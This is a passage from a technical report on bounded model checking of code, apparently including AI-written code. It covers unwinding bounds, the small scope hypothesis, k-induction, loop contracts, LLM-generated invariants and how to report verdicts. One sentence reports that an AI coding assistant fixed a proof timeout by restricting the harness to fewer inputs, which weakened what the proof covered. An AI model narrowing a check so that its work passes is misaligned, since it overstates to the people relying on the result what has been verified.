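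| A structure resizes or rebalances | An array that grows after 16 elements | 17 insertions | Start with a full array |
| Memory runs out | A pool of 32 packet buffers that the program never frees | 33 packets | Let any allocation fail |
| A loop never ends | A date calculation that stops making progress | No finite number of iterations | Assert that each iteration makes progress |

Several of these changes start the program in the middle of its work, so the checker doesn't have to follow the long execution that leads there. They can also produce false alarms. For example, a counter that starts at 255 will overflow immediately, even if the real list never has more than ten elements.

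### An array that grows after 16 elements

The C function below adds a number to a growable array. The array starts with room for 16 integers of four bytes each, and doubles its capacity when it is full.

```c
struct vec { int *data; size_t len, cap; };

void push(struct vec *v, int x) {
  if (v->len == v->cap) {
    v->cap = 2 * v->cap;
    v->data = realloc(v->data, v->cap);
  }
  v->data[v->len] = x;
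  v->len++;
}
```

The code passes `realloc` the number of elements, but `realloc` takes a size in bytes. On the 17th call, the capacity rises to 32, and the function requests only 32 bytes, which is room for eight integers. It then writes to position 16, far past the end of the buffer.

A harness that starts with an empty array and calls `push` up to 16 times will pass with every unwinding assertion enabled. Raising the unwinding bound changes nothing, because the harness never makes a 17th call. A coverage report would show that the two lines that enlarge the array never run.

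A different harness creates an array with an arbitrary capacity of at least 1, fills any part of it, and calls `push` only once. The checker can then choose a full array with a capacity of 1. The function requests two bytes and writes four bytes beyond them, so the check fails without any loop. The real program never has an array that small, but the counterexample exposes the same mistake. In other code, an impossible starting state could cause a false alarm, so the harness has to specify which states are valid.

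### A loop that never ends

On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30 GB Zune media players froze for 24 hours. Course notes from the University of Washington reproduce the cause in a simplified version of the code that converted a number of days into a year. Rewritten in C, the loop is:

```c
while (days > 365) {
  if (!leap)
    days -= 365;
  else if (days > 366)
    days -= 366;
}
```

On the last day of a leap year, `days` is 366. The loop runs because 366 is greater than 365, but the program subtracts 366 only when `days` is greater than 366, so `days` never changes and the loop never ends.

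No unwinding bound is large enough for this input. With unwinding assertions on, the check fails at every bound, in the same way it fails for a correct loop that needs more iterations than the bound allows. With them off, the checker discards the execution that never ends, and the program can pass at every bound.

The course notes suggest raising the bound and watching which input keeps the loop running. At each bound from 1 to 5, the smallest such value of `days` was 366. This is a sign that the loop may never end, but a loop that always ran a thousand times would also produce the same input at all five bounds. This loop provably never ends, because its second iteration begins in the same state as its first.

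A progress assertion finds the problem much sooner. The program saves `days` at the start of each iteration and asserts at the end that it has decreased. With a bound of 1, the checker reports a violation for `days = 366` in a leap year.

### The midpoint overflow in binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a bug in the version he had written for Java's standard library, which calculated the middle position like this:

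```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Here `low` and `high` are the first and last positions in the range. If their sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, it wraps round to a negative number, and the program tries to read a negative position. Java throws an exception, while in C the result is unpredictable.

Bloch put the threshold at 2³⁰ elements, roughly a billion, but the overflow strictly requires one more. In an array of 2³⁰ elements, neither position can exceed 2³⁰ − 1, so the sum is at most 2³¹ − 2, which still fits. With 1,073,741,825 elements, a search for a value larger than all the others ends with both positions at 2³⁰, and their sum overflows.

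The bug went unnoticed in the Java library for about nine years. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* had contained the same mistake for two decades, although Bentley had proved his program correct and tested it. He had described the line as computing the average of the two positions, but it gives the wrong result when the addition overflows.

The size limit, rather than the unwinding bound, hides the bug. Binary search halves the range on each iteration, so searching 1,073,741,825 elements takes at most 31 iterations, and `--unwind 32` would be enough. Input-bounded proofs for arrays of up to 16 elements and up to a million elements are both correct.

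A checker can find this overflow without an array. The documentation for SBV, a Haskell library that uses SMT solvers, models only the midpoint calculation, with two arbitrary 32-bit integers as inputs, and its check reports an overflow in the addition. A C harness could do the same by assuming `0 <= low && low <= high`. If the harness also assumed that `high` was below 1,000, the check would pass again.

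The usual fix is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never forms the large sum. Bloch's original suggestion for C relied on signed overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. He added a correction in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

### The undersized stack in TimSort

TimSort is the default method for sorting objects in Java. It divides an array into runs, which are stretches already in order, and keeps their lengths on a stack while it merges neighbouring runs. Each run is supposed to be longer than the next one, and longer than the next two combined. Run lengths that follow this rule grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, so even a huge array should need only a short stack.

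The Java developers relied on the rule to choose fixed stack sizes. But de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, describe how they tried to prove the code correct and found that the merging step checks only the top three runs. Their example starts with these run lengths, the last of which has just arrived:

120, 80, 25, 20, 30

Because 25 is less than 30, TimSort merges the runs of 25 and 20:

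120, 80, 45, 30

The top three runs now satisfy the rule, since 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. TimSort therefore stops merging, even though 120 breaks the rule because it is less than 80 + 45. With enough of these violations, the stack can hold more runs than the developers allowed for.

| Array size | Stack entries needed | Stack entries allocated |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | 5 |
| 160 | 5 | 10 |
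| 65,536 | 21 | 19, later 24 |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

The middle column is for arrays that de Gouw and colleagues built to make the stack as long as possible. By their formula, 17 entries would have been enough for 65,536 elements if the rule had held.

OpenJDK's developers had already responded to an earlier bug report by raising one of TimSort's stack sizes from 19 to 24. A later report, *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, includes a program that crashes the sort with an array of 67,108,864 elements. The crash depends on how the elements are arranged as well as how many there are, so an ordinary test with a very large array would probably pass.

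OpenJDK then raised the size from 40 to 49 entries. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) showed that this was still too small by constructing an input that needs 50. Python, Android and two other projects with the same fault had corrected the merging step instead. De Gouw and colleagues also proved that a corrected Java version does not throw this exception on any input, but they did not prove that it sorts correctly.

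OpenJDK's changes resemble the language-model patch that raised a limit from 80 to 81. The code would have passed a bounded check with short arrays both before and after each change.

A better property would have exposed the fault much earlier. The harness could give the merging step five arbitrary run lengths, the first four of which satisfy the rule, and add their lengths instead of merging the data. It would then assert the rule for the whole stack. The five numbers above are a counterexample to that assertion, and the harness doesn't have to create an array.

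### Known defects in four operating systems

Binary search and TimSort show that some defects appear only on very large inputs, but not how common such defects are. The study of embedded operating systems by Amusuo and colleagues, described earlier, gives some idea. They took 89 memory-safety defects from a public vulnerability database and put them back into FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT, mostly by removing the checks that had fixed them. One researcher restored the defects, while others wrote the harnesses knowing only which functions to examine.

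| Result | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found with the original harness | 66 |
| Found with larger loop bounds | 4 |
| Found with longer strings | 1 |
| Found after adding source files | 3 |
| Checker ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

The original harnesses found 74% of the defects, and wider checks found another 9%. The checks also exposed 19 unreported defects, 17 of which were out-of-bounds reads or writes. Low bounds were therefore enough to find many real errors.

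Five defects appeared only at a larger bound, which the researchers had not tried because they stopped at full line coverage. Four of them involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. The copying line counted as covered the first time it ran, when the buffer still had plenty of room. The fifth, CVE-2020-14935, was also caused by a loop that accessed a fixed-size buffer.

Detecting CVE-2023-6749 also required an input string limit of 32. The harness used the default of 20, so raising only the loop bound would not have exposed it.

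Coverage is still useful for finding mistakes in a harness, and low coverage is a good reason to distrust a pass. For example, one of FreeRTOS's own harnesses covered only 11% of the code because an assumption fixed the packet length at an invalid value. But even full coverage doesn't show that the bounds are high enough.

The amount of code in each check mattered more than the bounds. Nine defects depended on code outside the original check, compared with five that depended on larger bounds. Three of the nine appeared only after the researchers included another source file. The other six also needed another file, but adding it made the checker run out of memory on a server with 188 GB.

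In this study, 63% of the loop bounds were 2 or 3. This supports the use of low bounds less than it seems to, because the researchers chose the bounds to cover the code, not to expose every defect.

The sample may also understate how common late defects are, because it contains only defects that people had already found and reported. A fault that appears only with a billion elements can exist for years before anyone adds it to a vulnerability database.

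### The small scope hypothesis

Low bounds are often justified by the small scope hypothesis. A scope limits the number of objects in an input, such as nodes in a tree. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to a 1996 paper by Jackson and Damon. Daniel Jackson later wrote in *Software Abstractions*, his book on the modelling language Alloy, that even a small scope contains an enormous number of cases and so "often suffices to find subtle bugs".

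Applied to a bounded checker, the argument is:

1. Most faults have at least one small trigger.
2. The checker examines every small input.
3. So the checker finds most faults.

The conclusion follows only if "small" has the same meaning in both premises and each fault breaks a property the checker tests. It is also a claim about faults in general, so even if it is true, a particular program that passes may contain one of the exceptions.

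An input-bounded proof satisfies the second premise for every input the harness allows. A truncated pass does not satisfy it, because the checker may discard part of an execution even on a small input. The premise can also fail because of limitations in the tool. Two of the defects that Amusuo and colleagues missed involved `sprintf`, a C text-formatting function that CBMC did not support.

The premise about small triggers needs evidence, and Jackson's point about the number of cases supports it only indirectly. Arrays of up to ten elements, no matter how many there are, cannot trigger a fault that requires at least eleven.

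The hypothesis can still help a grader interpret a pass. Suppose that a share b of programs are faulty, that the check catches a share q of the faulty ones, and that every correct program passes. Then:

share of passing programs that are faulty = b(1 − q) / (1 − bq)

If 20% of programs are faulty and the check catches 95% of them, about 1.2% of the passing programs are faulty. If it catches only half, the figure is 11%. The grader therefore needs to know q for the kind of code in question, and can't work it out from the pass rate alone.

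### Tests of the hypothesis

Researchers have tested the hypothesis by making small changes to correct programs and counting how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail on small inputs. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues did this with ten Java data structures, including search trees, heaps and hash sets. They created about 200 to 300 mutants of each and ran them on every valid input up to size five or seven, depending on the structure. For eight of the ten structures, more than 90% of the mutants failed on these inputs.

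Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no input can catch them. For one of the other two structures, all the surviving mutants that the researchers inspected were of this kind. The researchers could not determine whether the remaining structure's survivors were too, but those mutants also passed when the limit rose to eight.

These results support the hypothesis, but for five of the ten structures, the last increase in the size limit still caught additional mutants. The largest gain was for Fibonacci heaps, where the share of mutants caught rose from 81% at size four to 89% at size five.

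Marinov and colleagues also found that full coverage came too early. One mutant changed this loop in the code that removes an element from a search tree:

```java
while (temp.right.right != null) {
    temp = temp.right;
}
```

The mutant replaced `temp.right` in the loop body with `left.right`. Since `temp` starts out equal to `left`, the two versions do the same thing in the first iteration. Trees of up to four nodes cover all the code in the removal method but never cause a second iteration. With five nodes, the original moves further down the tree, while the mutant keeps returning to the same node and never stops.

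Another experiment compared small exhaustive tests with the same number of random inputs from a larger range. The random inputs caught fewer mutants for five structures, the same number for three and more for two. In both cases where they caught more, the exhaustive test had stopped at size four. This suggests that a grader who can check only up to a very low limit should add some random tests with larger inputs.

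Oetsch and colleagues ran a similar experiment on answer-set programs, which describe the solution to a problem as logical rules. They used 20 benchmark problems and measured scope by the number of different constants in the input. For graph colouring, the share of mutants caught rose from 22% at scope 2 to 95% at scope 4. They concluded that small scopes were enough to catch every mutant that behaved differently from the original.

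That conclusion relies partly on manual inspection of the remaining mutants, or a random sample of them. The catch rates had not always levelled off; for one benchmark, the rate rose from 47% to 75% at the largest scope tested.

Oetsch and colleagues also proved that no general method can decide whether passing at a given scope implies correctness, even for a simple class of logic programs without negation. But for some restricted classes, researchers can prove that passing at a certain scope does imply correctness. Momtahan points out in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* that such a threshold would reduce the need to rely on the small scope hypothesis.

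### Constants that set the trigger size

The main objection to the hypothesis is that the size of the smallest input that triggers a fault often depends on a constant in the code. If a queue holds 10,000 items and the program mishandles a full queue, no sequence of fewer than 10,000 insertions can reveal the fault. Raising the capacity to 20,000 doubles that minimum without making the code more complicated.

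The experiments on Java data structures could easily miss this problem because their mutants replaced operators, variables and method calls but did not introduce fixed-capacity buffers. Such small changes to a search tree are poor evidence of how often programmers forget to check the length of a string.

One way to address this is to choose the bound from the constants, which AutoSOUP attempts with a language model. Amusuo and colleagues suggest that static analysis of loop conditions and buffer accesses could also supply such bounds. Of the loops that needed their own bound, 59% either ran a fixed number of iterations or handled strings, so static analysis could help with many of them.

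This works less well when the relevant number is large or hard to identify. The number 40 appears in TimSort's source code, but nothing beside it indicates that the stack can overflow with 67 million elements. In binary search, the limit comes from the range of the integer type.

If checking up to the necessary bound takes too much computation, the grader can shrink the constant instead. Changing the queue's capacity from 10,000 to 3 lets the checker fill it with three insertions. But a smaller version can lose the original bug, as with the programs that Viverra reduced. Constants may also depend on one another. TimSort's stack sizes, for example, assume a minimum run length of 16, so if a grader lowered the stack sizes alone, the checker could report an overflow even in the corrected version.

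Whether a smaller integer type exposes the overflow bug in binary search can depend on the language. With 8-bit signed positions in Rust, the midpoint addition overflows once the array has 65 elements, and a search of that size takes at most seven iterations. In C, 8-bit positions hide the bug because C converts small integers to `int` before adding them, so the sum of two 8-bit numbers always fits.

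### What is known about AI-written code

All these frequencies come from human-written code or small changes to it. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of how large an input is needed to trigger the defects in AI-written code. In the FormAI sample, most of the programs with known violations already failed at a bound of 1, which fits the hypothesis. But the models that wrote those programs are old, and the figures leave out any defect that the larger bounds also missed.

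AI-written code could have more or fewer of these defects than human-written code. Models learn from human code, so they may reproduce familiar mistakes such as the midpoint overflow, but they may also have learned the standard corrections. If developers repeatedly test and repair the code with small inputs, the remaining defects will tend to be ones that only larger inputs trigger, whether a person or a model wrote the first version.

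Graders could collect the missing data from the violations they already find. For each confirmed defect, they can lower the harness's size limit until the check passes, as long as every unwinding assertion still holds. The smallest limit that still produces the violation is the trigger size. Graders could then count how many defects a lower limit would have missed. To learn about defects beyond the highest limit, they would also need the inputs from failures that users report later.

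## From a bounded result to an unbounded proof

An unbounded proof covers every number of iterations and every input the specification allows, so it can rule out defects beyond the bound, which a bounded check can't do however high the bound is. A grader can get an unbounded proof in four ways, each of which depends on its own premise.

| Route | Premise | Does it prove that the loop ends? |
|---|---|---|
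| Full unwinding | Every loop has a fixed limit, and the harness excludes no permitted input | Yes, except for empty infinite loops in CBMC |
| Completeness threshold | A separate argument shows that a few input sizes stand for all of them | Only for the sizes checked |
| k-induction | After enough safe iterations in a row, the next one is always safe | Not through the inductive step |
| Loop contract | An invariant holds on entry and survives every iteration | Only with an extra clause |

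### Unwinding every loop completely

An input-bounded proof is already unbounded if the harness allows every input the specification allows. For example, a function that counts the ones in a 32-bit integer by testing each bit always loops 32 times. If it passes with `--unwind 33` and every unwinding assertion holds, the result covers all 2³² inputs, so a larger bound would add nothing.

In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that produced thousands of proofs like this. Their tool, Autoharness, writes a harness that calls a function with every value its input types allow. Kani verified 11,970 of the 16,748 harnesses, and all but 295 of those passed without a contract. The harnesses without contracts don't restrict their inputs and run with unwinding assertions on, so a pass covers every input.

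Autoharness skipped another 17,207 functions. More than half were generic, meaning they work on many types. Kani could not generate the inputs for a further 3,826, which included references and raw pointers. Rust functions usually receive strings and arrays of arbitrary length through references, so the skipped functions probably include many that would need a size limit.

A fixed limit can also be so high that the check takes too long to be practical, as when Kani could not finish checking a greatest common divisor function in an hour.

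### When one array size stands for all

Even when a function accepts arrays of any length, it may be possible to prove that if it fails on any array, it also fails on an array of one of a few particular sizes. Those sizes then form a completeness threshold. The term comes from work on finite-state systems, where it means a number k such that a system with no violation in its first k steps has none at all.

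Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, adapted the idea to input sizes. For a program c whose input x can be anything in a set X, a subset Q is a completeness threshold if:

c(x) is memory-safe for every x in Q ⇒ c(x) is memory-safe for every x in X

Their main example is a family of loops over an array `a` of size s. Each loop counts i from L to s − R and reads `a[i + Z]`, where L, R and Z are constants. The table shows three of these loops.

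| L | R | Z | Elements read | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | `a[0]` to `a[s-1]` | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | `a[2]` to `a[s+1]` | Safe | Error | Error |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | `a[2]` to `a[s]` | Safe | Safe | Error |

The third program passes at sizes 0 and 1 only because its loop never runs. In general, the loop runs at least once if s ≥ L + R. The lowest index it reads is then L + Z and the highest is s − R + Z, so an error occurs in exactly two cases:

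- L + Z < 0
- s − R + Z ≥ s, which simplifies to Z ≥ R

Neither condition now contains the size s, so every array large enough for the loop to run gives the same answer, and checking one such size is enough. For the first program, a pass at size 1 proves it is safe at every size. For the third, the grader has to check a size of 2 or above.

Whether the midpoint calculation in binary search overflows depends on the array's size, because the positions that the program adds grow with the array. Any completeness threshold for that program therefore has to include an array of more than a billion elements.

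Under this definition, any set of sizes, even the empty set, is a threshold for a safe program. A threshold is therefore useful only if someone can establish it without first knowing whether the program is safe, as the argument above does for the whole family of loops.

Reinhard and colleagues derived their thresholds by hand, for programs that traverse arrays without allocating or freeing memory. They also assumed that integers never overflow. They showed that thresholds for parts of a program can sometimes be combined, and that code unrelated to the array's size doesn't affect the threshold for that size. They hoped to automate the method and connect it to CBMC. If a program has such a threshold, a grader no longer needs the small scope hypothesis for it.

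### k-induction

ESBMC can prove properties of loops that have no fixed limit by k-induction. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* describes three checks, which the tool repeats with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- The base case looks for a violation in the first k iterations. This is ordinary bounded model checking.
- The forward condition tests whether any execution can continue after k iterations. If none can, the loop is fully unwound.
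- The inductive step starts from arbitrary values for every variable that the loop changes. It assumes that the property holds for k − 1 iterations and checks the next one.

To write these as formulas, let T(s, s′) mean that one iteration takes the program from state s to state s′. Init describes the state before the loop, G is the loop condition, and φ(sᵢ) means that the assertion holds in iteration i. Each check succeeds if its formula has no solution:

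- Base case B(k): Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))
- Forward condition F(k): Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ G(sₖ)
- Inductive step I(k): T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ φ(s₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₖ₋₁) ∧ ¬φ(sₖ)

The program is correct if the base case and either of the other two checks succeed. To see why the inductive step is enough, suppose the assertion first fails in iteration n. If n is at most k, the base case finds the failure. If n is larger, the k − 1 iterations before iteration n were safe, so the last k iterations are a solution to I(k).

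The base case is essential because the inductive step alone can succeed even if an assertion fails in every iteration. For k of 2 or more, the step assumes that the assertion held in earlier iterations, and it succeeds because that assumption is never true.

The following loop can run any number of times, because `nondet_bool()` may return either true or false:

```c
unsigned x = 0, y = 0;
while (nondet_bool()) {
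  x = y;
  y = 3 * y;
  assert(x == 0);
}
```

The assertion always holds because both variables stay at zero. But at k = 1, the inductive step can start with `y = 1`, which sets `x` to 1 and violates the assertion. The real program never reaches that state, but the formula doesn't exclude it.

At k = 2, the step assumes that the assertion held in the first iteration, which means `y` was zero when that iteration began. `y` is still zero afterwards, so the second iteration sets `x` to zero again and the formula has no solution. Together with a base case of two iterations, this proves the assertion for any number of iterations.

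Raising k doesn't always help. Suppose the first line of the loop body were `if (nondet_bool()) x = y;`. For any k, the solver could start with `x = 0` and `y = 1`, skip the copy for k − 1 iterations, and then copy `y` into `x`. So the inductive step fails for every k, even though the assertion is still true in the real program.

The remedy is an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every iteration. If we assume the invariant `y == 0` here, the original loop passes at k = 1 and the modified one at k = 2.

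ESBMC can find some invariants by calculating the range of values that each variable can take. According to Dantas and colleagues, this let the tool prove up to 7% more programs correct by k-induction. Users can also supply their own invariants. In the mode recommended by ESBMC's *Loop Invariants*, the tool first checks that the invariant holds on entry to the loop and that an arbitrary iteration preserves it, then uses it in k-induction. If the invariant is true but too weak for the inductive step, ESBMC may still prove the program correct by unwinding the loop completely. According to the same page, ESBMC does not yet handle nested loops with several invariants correctly.

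### Loop contracts

CBMC and Kani use invariants differently, through loop contracts, which replace unwinding altogether. Kani's documentation illustrates this with a countdown from any 64-bit unsigned integer of at least 1, shown here in slightly different code:

```rust
let mut x: u64 = kani::any();
kani::assume(x >= 1);

#[kani::loop_invariant(x >= 1)]
while x > 1 {
    x -= 1;
}

assert!(x == 1);
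```

Unwinding this loop completely would take more than 10¹⁹ copies. Kani instead translates it into a program with no loop:

```rust
assert!(x >= 1);           // on entry
x = kani::any();
kani::assume(x >= 1);      // start of an arbitrary iteration
if x > 1 {
    x -= 1;
    assert!(x >= 1);       // after that iteration
    kani::assume(false);   // this path ends here
}
assert!(x == 1);           // on exit
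```

The first assertion checks the invariant before the loop. Kani then lets `x` be any value that satisfies the invariant, so checking one iteration covers them all. If the loop condition is true, the body runs once and must preserve the invariant. If the condition is false, the loop has ended with `x` at least 1 and not above 1, so `x` equals 1, which proves the final assertion. On the documentation's version, Kani reported no failures among 99 checks and took about 0.4 seconds.

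Starting from an arbitrary iteration can also expose defects that would otherwise need a large bound. In `copy8`, which writes `n` bytes to an eight-byte buffer, that iteration can start with `i = 8` and overflow the buffer immediately. The same overflow would show up with a 10,000-byte buffer, without any extra copies of the loop.

The invariant alone doesn't prove that the loop ends. For that, the user has to add a decreases clause, here `#[kani::loop_decreases(x)]`, which names a whole number that must fall in each iteration and can't fall forever. Delmas and colleagues write the condition for an invariant I, a loop condition G, a loop body B and a measure d as follows:

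{I ∧ G ∧ d = d₀ ∧ d₀ ≥ 0} B {0 ≤ d < d₀}

If the invariant and loop condition hold when an iteration starts with the measure at d₀, the measure must end that iteration below d₀ but not below zero. Kani warns the user if this clause is missing.

The Zune date calculation shows why the decreases clause matters. Unwinding assertions fail on its loop. With a loop contract that has no decreases clause, however, the checker can prove that `days` is at most 365 after the loop, because this is true whenever the loop ends. Switching from unwinding to such a contract would therefore hide the infinite loop. Adding a decreases clause with `days` as the measure would reveal it, as the progress assertion did.

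CBMC has equivalent clauses for C and also accepts a list of measures, for loops where no single number decreases on every iteration. Kani accepts the same syntax but does not yet handle these lists correctly, and it can't prove that recursive functions terminate.

Contracts can save a great deal of time. For the greatest common divisor function, Delmas and colleagues replaced the unfinished check with one that took 0.54 seconds and also proved that the loop ends. But the new check proves a weaker property of the result. The bounded harness asserted that the result divides both inputs, while the contract's postcondition requires only that the result is above zero, so a function that always returned 1 would satisfy it. The invariant implies the stronger property, but the solver could not derive that property automatically.

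A contract doesn't by itself make a result unbounded. *KaPilot* (2026), which describes a system for generating Kani specifications with language models, includes a verified contract for `strlen`, which measures the length of a string. Its harness supplies an array of 32 bytes and sets an unwinding bound of 33, so the result doesn't cover longer strings.

Linked structures can be harder, because the invariant may need to describe every node and pointer. For Rust's `LinkedList`, contributors to the standard library campaign used VeriFast, a deductive verifier, to prove 19 functions safe for lists of any length. They first had to make small changes to the source code, but a separate checker confirmed that the changed version includes every behaviour of the original, so the proof also holds for the original. Viverra's bound reduction has no comparable check linking the reduced program to the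 one it delivers.

### Invariants written by language models

Developers rarely write loop invariants, so this kind of proof could become much more common if language models can supply them. Models make mistakes, but a checker that tests each invariant can catch them. Three unsuitable invariants for Kani's countdown show what happens:

| Proposed invariant | Result |
|---|---|
| `x >= 2` | Fails on entry when `x` is 1 |
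| `x == on_entry(x)`, meaning that `x` never changes | Fails after one iteration |
| `true` | Passes both of those checks, but the final assertion fails |

The last invariant is correct but too weak. It allows the arbitrary iteration to start with `x = 0`, a state the real program never reaches, so the checker reports a spurious violation. All three mistakes waste time, but none produces a false proof.

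*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. Its system uses a verifier to check whether the proposed invariant holds in every execution, and whether the desired property holds in executions that satisfy the invariant. If both checks succeed, the property holds in every execution, because assuming an invariant that always holds excludes no executions. The theorem requires the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never reports a false statement as proved. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which language models propose invariants and ESBMC checks every candidate.

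A correct invariant may not be useful. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the goal is to prove that `x` never equals 700. The invariant `x > 0` is true but doesn't help, because 700 is also positive. Showing that `x` always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 proves the goal, because 700 is divisible by 7.

They tested nine models on 866 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. GPT-5.2 did best, with verified invariants for 710 programs, or 82%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had 342. However, the verifier could already prove most of these programs without help, so the main benefit of the invariants was speed. With GPT-5.2's invariants, it solved 21 more programs within 60 seconds than it did alone, but only one more within 500 seconds.

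Sun and colleagues tested whether BMC-Agent could also write annotations for full proofs. BMC-Agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, had five attempts at each of 251 C programs, and Frama-C, a deductive verifier, checked the results. It succeeded on 209 programs, while AutoSpec, a specialised tool using the same model, succeeded on 219. Each tool solved 121 of the 133 programs from a widely used set of invariant problems. Of the other 118, BMC-Agent solved 88 and AutoSpec solved 98.

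The models in these experiments are older than today's strongest ones, so current success rates are probably higher. But most of the programs are small benchmarks, and results on large projects could be worse.

Delmas and colleagues worked on a larger project, Hifitime, a Rust library for handling time. An AI coding assistant wrote the contracts and ran Kani, while a researcher chose the functions and reviewed the contracts. They produced 153 proofs and found six previously unknown bugs. For one loop of up to 19 iterations, a contract reduced the checking time from 91.8 to 0.2 seconds.

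Kani rejected three of the assistant's attempts, two because they timed out and one because it did not compile. These failures therefore show that the assistant had to revise its work, but not how often Kani would catch a false claim. The assistant fixed one timeout by restricting the harness to a single time scale, which made the proof possible but meant that it covered fewer inputs.

The protection against wrong invariants doesn't extend to preconditions, because the checker assumes a function's preconditions when it verifies the function. If a model gives `copy8` the precondition `n <= 8`, the function passes even if its callers exceed that limit. Kani will check the precondition at each call if the grader verifies the callers too. Cook and colleagues also tried using a language model to turn written safety comments into contracts, and they still require a person to review each contract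 before adding it to the library.

### Unbounded verdicts that are wrong

All four routes rely on the checker being correct. Sun and colleagues compared several verifiers on two sets of C tasks from SV-COMP. The first set has 20 safe tasks and 7 faulty ones from the AWS C Common library, and the second has the 29 faulty Linux driver tasks mentioned earlier. The table shows the results for CBMC, ESBMC with k-induction, and CPAchecker, which simplifies a program and refines the simplified version when it is too coarse.

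| Result | CBMC | ESBMC with k-induction | CPAchecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AWS tasks proved (of 20) | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| False alarms on safe AWS tasks | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Faulty AWS tasks caught (of 7) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Faulty driver tasks caught (of 29) | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Faulty driver tasks declared safe | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ESBMC reported that the faulty driver task `megaraid_mm` was safe. A k-induction proof is supposed to cover every number of loop iterations, so a grader who trusted the verdict would have had no reason to try a larger bound. CBMC gave no verdict on the faulty drivers it missed, which is less informative than a correct proof but much less risky than a false one.

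The AWS results don't show that CBMC is generally better at proving programs safe. BMC-Agent's own CBMC run, which used practically the same queries and also proved 18 tasks, had an unwinding bound of 64. Proving a property for any number of iterations can be harder than checking it up to a bound. This might explain why ESBMC left some tasks unresolved, but it doesn't explain ESBMC's three false alarms or its wrong verdict on the driver.

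Across both sets, ESBMC declared 14 tasks safe, and one of those verdicts was wrong. Fourteen verdicts are too few to estimate an error rate, and a newer version may behave differently. Still, the error fits the experience of the FormAI group, who found flaws in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction while grading their dataset.

A grader can look for such errors by running a different tool with a large bound. A confirmed counterexample would show that the supposed proof is wrong. CBMC and Kani are a poor pair for this because they share most of their machinery.

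### What an unbounded proof still assumes

Even if the tool makes no mistakes, an unbounded proof covers only the properties the tool checked. In the standard library campaign, 622 functions marked `unsafe` passed without any precondition, although that label usually means callers must follow some rule. According to Cook and colleagues, either these functions are harmless in the ways Kani checks, or Kani doesn't fully cover the ways they can go wrong. Telling these cases apart takes human review or another kind of analysis.

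The meaning of a property can also change. Rust has no ratified formal specification, and there are competing proposals for when two pointers may refer to the same memory. A future decision could invalidate a proof that is correct under today's assumptions.

A proof also depends on how accurately the checker models the code's environment, because checkers often replace system calls and external libraries with simplified models called stubs. For example, Delmas and colleagues describe a check of the code that limits input and output in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for Amazon. The harness replaces the system clock with a stub that may return any time no earlier than the previous one. If the real clock ever ran backwards, the result would not apply. Kani also assumes that only one thread is running, so its proofs don't cover errors that arise when threads interact.

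Finally, Kani's proof is about the source code, so if the Rust compiler introduces an error when it generates the machine code that users run, the program can fail even though the proof is correct.

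## How to report bounded verdicts next to unbounded proofs

A grader who uses several of these methods will get results of different kinds, and a single column headed "verified" does not distinguish them. Sun and colleagues use such a column in the comparison of verifiers described earlier. It counts BMC-Agent's passes with an unwinding bound of 64 together with ESBMC's proofs by k-induction. It also doesn't show whether the bounded passes had unwinding assertions on.

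### The strongest true sentence for each verdict

Each kind of result supports a different claim. In the table, `f` is the function under test, and an input is "allowed" if it satisfies the harness's assumptions.

| Verdict | Strongest sentence a report may print |
|---|---|
| Unbounded proof | For every input in the specification, no execution of `f` violates the listed properties. |
| Input-bounded proof | For every allowed input of size N or less, no execution of `f` violates the listed properties. |
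| Truncated pass | For every allowed input, no execution of `f` violates the listed properties before some loop exceeds its bound. |
| Violation | On the input shown, `f` violates this property at this line. |
| Unwinding failure | At least one allowed execution exceeds the bound on this loop. |
| Unknown | The checker stopped after this much time or memory without a verdict. |

If a proof used k-induction or a loop contract without a decreases clause, the report should add that the proof doesn't show that `f` terminates. If the harness replaced a called function with a model, the report should say that a violation applies only to that model until someone reproduces it in the compiled program.

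The words "verified", "safe" and "not vulnerable" don't appear in the table because each of them could describe any of the first three rows.

The rows are not ordered by how much the checker examined. In the `copy8` example, the truncated pass covered every execution that the input-bounded proof covered, plus the first five writes of every longer execution. But the sentence reporting the truncated pass is harder to use, because the reader has to work out which inputs finish within the bound, and in some programs none do. A grader with a truncated pass can often get the clearer claim by limiting the input size and rerunning the check with unwinding assertions on.

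### What another grader needs

The table shows what a report should record about one program, with an entry for the `copy8` run that allows `n` up to 4. The version, resource limits and running time are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
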